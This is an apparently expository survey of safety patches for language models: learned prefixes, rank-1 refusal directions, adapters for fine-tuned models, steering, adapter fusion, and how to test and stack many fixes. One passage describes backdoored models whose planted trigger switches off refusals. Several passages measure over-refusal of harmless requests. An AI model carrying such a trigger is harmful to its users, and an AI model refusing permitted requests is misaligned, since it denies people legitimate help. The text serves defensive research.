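*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes an especially small patch. The model reads a prefix of 50 learned vectors before the user's text, as if they were extra words. The model's weights don't change, so this is not a low-rank update. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix has about 205,000 numbers, roughly 1/200 as many as a rank-16 LoRA adapter. The prefix is trained first to make the model imitate a safer model's replies, then with DPO to make those replies more likely relative to the original model's.

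On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the prefix cut the toxicity score by 69%. A rank-1 adapter did equally well, and a rank-16 adapter cut the score by 73%. The prefix slowed the model by 2.5% and the adapters by more than 22%, although merging an adapter into the weights would remove its delay.

Side effects varied by model. MMLU scores barely changed for two Llama models but fell from 49.4% to 44.0% for Aya-23, where the patch had suppressed toxic text most strongly. With a similar patch against gender bias, a model continued two different prompts about a friend with almost the same description of a sociable person who likes to travel. Such output would score perfectly on a test that only counts gendered words.

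Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, described a rank-1 patch that needs no training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through a chat model and subtract the average internal state for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $v$. The patch for a weight matrix $W$ is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^TW)$$

For an input $x$, $v^TWx$ measures how far the layer's output points along $v$. In the base model it was calculated from, the patch multiplies that component by $1+\lambda$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a component of 1 becomes 1.2, and a component of −1 becomes −1.2. Han and Takahashi calculate the patch once for each base model, with a separate direction for each block, and add it to versions that other people have fine-tuned. The table shows the average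 change in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Fine-tuned versions of | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

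The patch made every group safer on average, but every group also refused more harmless requests, especially the larger models. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B versions did worse overall with the patch. Small differences are uncertain because the three automatic judges all agreed on only 22% of the answers they scored. Han and Takahashi advise developers to measure each patched model before a high-stakes release.

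The side effects depend heavily on how the direction is calculated. A full-strength version with one direction for the whole model raised Qwen3-1.7B's score for resisting cyber misuse by 26.8 points, but cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 26% to 5%. The harmless prompts used to calculate the direction originally included requests that only look dangerous. Replacing those with ordinary instructions turned a loss on harmless requests into a gain in both models tested. A trained patch can use such near-matches to learn where a rule stops applying, but this method only subtracts their average, which apparently pushes the model away from the way it answers them.

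In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) train a low-rank patch for models that customers have fine-tuned. The provider doesn't know in advance what a customer's data will do to the model, so training alternates between damaging a copy of the model and repairing it. The damage step fine-tunes the copy on harmful and ordinary examples. The repair step trains the patch to restore refusals in that copy while preserving its performance on ordinary tasks.

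Li and colleagues tested the patch on models fine-tuned on mixtures of task data and harmful examples. The patch raised the share of harmful requests that these models answered safely from between 1% and 20% to at least 94%, and task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points. This shows that one patch can work in weights that somebody else has changed. But they leave requests near the boundary of a rule to future work, so the patch may also block harmless requests.

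### How local a fix is

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how fixes affect requests similar to those a model had wrongly answered. For each of eight models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless requests, five with the same structure and five that reuse its key words. A precise fix would make the model refuse the original and its 19 variants but still answer the ten harmless requests.

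Steering methods push a model's internal state toward refusal while it runs. The table shows two of the four that were tested. CAST steers only when the input resembles a harmful one, and AlphaSteer learns how strongly to steer and is designed to leave ordinary answers unchanged.

| Method and model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbors answered | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.1 |
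| CAST, Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.5 |
| AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.9 |
| AlphaSteer, Mistral-7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | −10.3 |

With CAST, Llama refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighboring prompts, while its MMLU score hardly changed. With AlphaSteer, Mistral answered nearly all the neighboring prompts but lost ten points on MMLU. A developer therefore needs to test both neighboring prompts and MMLU, since a model can do well on one and show serious damage on the other. Steering doesn't change the weights, so these figures don't carry over to adapters, but the same tests work for adapters.

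A fix can also be too narrow. *Patcher* (2026) studies models in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that switches off refusals. If a user reports an unsafe answer and the developer corrects the model's response only to that prompt, the trigger still works in other contexts. Before writing a rule, the developer has to find out what the reported prompt has in common with other failures.

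### Several patches at once

Arif and colleagues also added three fixes to Llama-2-7B, one after another, to reduce toxic text, reduce gender bias and make the model refuse harmful requests. They either trained the same prefix on each problem in turn (sequential training) or froze each prefix and trained the next one with the earlier ones in place (stacking). Both methods replayed some earlier examples. For comparison, they averaged three separately trained prefixes. The table counts a prompt as toxic if any of 25 continuations was toxic.

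| Setup | Toxic prompts | Sentences with gendered words | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 70% | not reported |
| Three fixes, sequential | 85% | 18% | 94% |
| Three fixes, stacked | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| Three fixes, averaged | 99% | 56% | 8% |

The newest fix worked best and the oldest had nearly disappeared, much as in other experiments on forgetting. With only the first two fixes, the share of toxic prompts was 58% after sequential training and 83% with stacking, so the third fix made things worse again. With stacking, training never changed the first prefix and the model still read it before every request, yet most of its effect was gone, so keeping a patch's file intact doesn't preserve its behavior. Arif and colleagues conclude that simple concatenation can combine specialized patches, which is hard to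 reconcile with these results.

Adapters may lose less than prefixes because they work differently. In *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) combined one safety adapter with one task adapter on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They had trained the task adapter on 30 examples of absolute obedience, which made the model comply with harmful requests. They weighted the safety adapter by $\lambda$ and the task adapter by $1-\lambda$.

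| Weight of the safety adapter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with the worst harmfulness score | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

At 0.4, the merged model also tended to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Gudipudi and colleagues therefore describe 0.3 as the more balanced setting, although a third of the replies at that weight were still highly harmful. Raising the safety adapter's weight also lowers the task adapter's, and they didn't test the task adapter alone at 0.6, so part of the improvement may come from weakening it. This way of merging would not extend to a long list of fixes. If the weights of fifty adapters have to add up to 1, each gets 0.02 on average, and this safety adapter had almost no effect even at 0.1.

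| System | Form of the patch | Active at once | Tested together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes (Arif and colleagues) | 50 learned vectors | Up to three fixes | Yes, and the first fix mostly failed |
| Safety Direction Adapter (Han and Takahashi) | Rank-1 change to each adapted matrix | One patch | No other patch present |
| TRACE (Li and colleagues) | Low-rank adapter | One patch in a fine-tuned model | Only with the customer's changes |
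| Adapter fusion (Gudipudi and colleagues) | Two LoRA adapters of equal rank | One safety and one task adapter | Yes, for harmfulness, over-refusal and MMLU |

None of these systems comes close to fifty fixes. Canesse and colleagues name interference between many repairs as a problem for future work.

### Order and removal

Adding finished updates to the weights gives the same sum in any order. Order matters when an earlier patch affects how the developer trains a later one, or when something else changes the model in between.

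Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change: editing facts, removing dangerous knowledge and compressing the model. If $s_{AB}$ is the success of a fix when the developer applies change $A$ before change $B$, and $s_{BA}$ its success in the reverse order, the order sensitivity is

$$|s_{AB} - s_{BA}|$$

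On Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, the order of editing and compression often made a large difference. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, destroyed LoRA edits much faster when it came after editing than before. For quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, the better order depended on the method. Customers often run compressed models, so a vendor who tests a patch only on the full model may ship one that fails in use.

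The newest patch is the easiest to remove, because taking it out returns the model to a version the developer has already tested. If the developer trained the second patch with the first in place, removing only the first leaves a combination that nobody has trained or tested. Letting customers switch patches on and off separately creates more of these combinations.

When several rules share one adapter, no rule has its own part that can be removed separately. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a way to undo chosen fact edits by weakening some of the strongest components of the edited matrix. The method preserved most of the remaining edits, but undoing many at once was harder than undoing one because the targeted edits interfered with one another. Keeping the previous version of the adapter or retraining without the unwanted rule is a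 more dependable way to remove a safety rule.

Routing allows the cleanest removal of a patch. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives each edit its own frozen adapter and a set of keys, which record the model's internal state for the training inputs. The adapter switches on only when a new input falls within a small distance of a key, so deleting its keys restores the original answer. Luo and colleagues tested this on small, older models with tasks such as correcting answers to factual questions. Requiring a close match protects unrelated inputs, but a disguised harmful request could also fail to activate the adapter.

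### Four policies for a growing list of fixes

A developer can stack patches, retrain one adapter on all the fixes, group related fixes, or route between adapters. The table shows how many times the developer trains a rule if fifty fixes arrive one at a time. For grouping, it assumes ten groups of five, with only the group that receives the new fix being retrained.

| Policy | Rule trainings | Other costs | Typical failure |
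|---|---|---|---|
| Stack separate patches | 50 | Testing the whole stack each time | Old fixes weaken and refusals of harmless requests add up |
| Retrain one adapter on all fixes | 1,275 | Keeping the examples for every rule | One bad training run can damage every rule |
| Retrain one group | 150 | Merging the groups or routing between them | Rules in different groups clash |
| Route to one adapter per fix | 50 | Building and testing a router | The router misses a disguised request |

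At the earlier estimate of 150 seconds per rule training, retraining the full set after every fix takes about 53 hours in total, retraining it after every fifth fix takes about 11 hours (275 rule trainings), and retraining only one group each time takes about 6 hours. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to avoid retraining. A developer has a better reason if the old examples are no longer available or an attack needs a response the same day.

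File size matters little for adapters. A rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters takes up 80 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, so fifty would need 4 gigabytes. Stacked prefixes are less practical, because fifty of them would add 2,500 positions to the start of every request.

Retraining one adapter on all the training examples is the best default for rules that must hold for every user. For an urgent fault, the developer can ship a separate patch immediately and include its examples in the next full retraining. Software companies similarly release emergency fixes and later replace them with cumulative updates.

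Grouping rules makes sense when retraining the full set becomes too expensive or different teams own different rules. Rules belong in the same group if one request can trigger both, or if one rule permits something similar to what the other prohibits. Training them together can then teach the model where each rule applies. Similarity alone is a weaker reason to group rules, since random groups did almost as well as similar ones in Khan's experiments. Routing is best for rules tied to a known setting, such as a particular product.

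### How many tests a patch needs

Suppose a rule fails with probability $p$ on each independent test. It passes $m$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $m$ tests without a failure:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a rule fails at most 0.1% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Checking fifty rules separately this way takes about 150,000 tests. For 95% confidence that all fifty are within the limit, each rule needs about 6,900 tests without a failure.

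Even good rules will often fail a test that allows no errors. A rule that fails once in 10,000 requests has only a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, and fifty such rules will almost never all pass. The developer can allow a few failures by running more tests, with the number fixed in advance. About 4,700 tests with at most one failure support the same 0.1% limit, as do about 6,300 with at most two.

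Testing joint reliability takes far fewer cases. If each round tests all fifty rules once, 60 rounds without a failure, or 3,000 cases in total, show with 95% confidence that the whole set holds at least 95% of the time. But each rule gets only 60 tests, so one of them could still fail almost 5% of the time. This is adequate as a quick check after each change, but too weak for the final test of rules that people will try to break, because attackers look for the weakest rule.

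The calculation assumes independent tests. If 3,000 prompts are 100 requests in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the developer has only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of requests in the test, so the test has to include deliberate attempts to break the rule.

Automatic scoring creates another problem at such low failure rates. The classifier that Canesse and colleagues used missed 11 of 78 replies that people had judged to be refusals. At that rate, it would wrongly mark about 420 of 3,000 correct refusals as failures. People therefore have to read the reported failures and a sample of the passes.

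The 1,225 pairs of rules need tests too. Testing each pair with 3,000 prompts would take 3.7 million prompts, while 60 prompts per pair would take 73,500 and can rule out failure rates above about 5%. The developer can skip pairs that no realistic request could trigger together. There are 19,600 groups of three, so only those with an obvious connection, such as three limits on the length of a reply, are worth testing.

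Adding one rule to the existing fifty calls for a smaller set of tests:

| Test after adding a 51st rule | Cases |
|---|---|
| The new rule, including reworded and disguised requests | 3,000 |
| The 50 earlier rules, 60 cases each | 3,000 |
| The 50 pairs that include the new rule, 60 cases each | 3,000 |
| Harmless near-matches for all 51 rules, 60 cases each | 3,060 |
| General ability | Standard benchmarks |

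The full tests of every rule and pair can wait for a major release or a complete retraining. For harmless requests that resemble those a rule covers, the developer should compare each answer with the original model's and count new refusals and clearly worse replies. Measuring general ability requires several benchmarks with different answer formats. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a score near 65% has a random error of about 0.8 points either way, and a smaller drop may be due to chance. Comparing the original and patched models question by question makes it easier to detect small drops. If customers run a compressed model, the developer has to run these tests on that version too.

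### When to stop stacking

The developer should set limits before adding the first patch and always measure against the original model, so that small losses can't build up unnoticed. It is time to retrain when any of these happens:

- An earlier rule falls below its required reliability.
- Refusals of harmless near-matches have risen by more than one percentage point in total.
- General ability has dropped by more than chance would explain.
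- A new patch works only after the developer changes the strength of an older one.
- The stack has reached three patches.

The one-point limit is a choice, and a developer of a medical assistant might set it lower. It already excludes some single patches. With the Safety Direction Adapter, for example, the share of harmless requests that fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered fell 4.4 points. The limit of three is deliberately cautious. In the experiment with prefixes, the first fix had lost most of its effect by then. Developers who have tested larger stacks of their own adapters can raise this limit.

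The developer should retrain from the original base model, using the examples for every rule and its harmless near-matches. The new adapter then replaces the whole stack, which the developer keeps in case the new adapter has to be withdrawn. If a rule still fails, the developer can train it alone on the same base model. If it fails there too, it needs better examples or a different method. If it works alone but not in the full set, it may need more training or a higher rank, unless it contradicts another rule.
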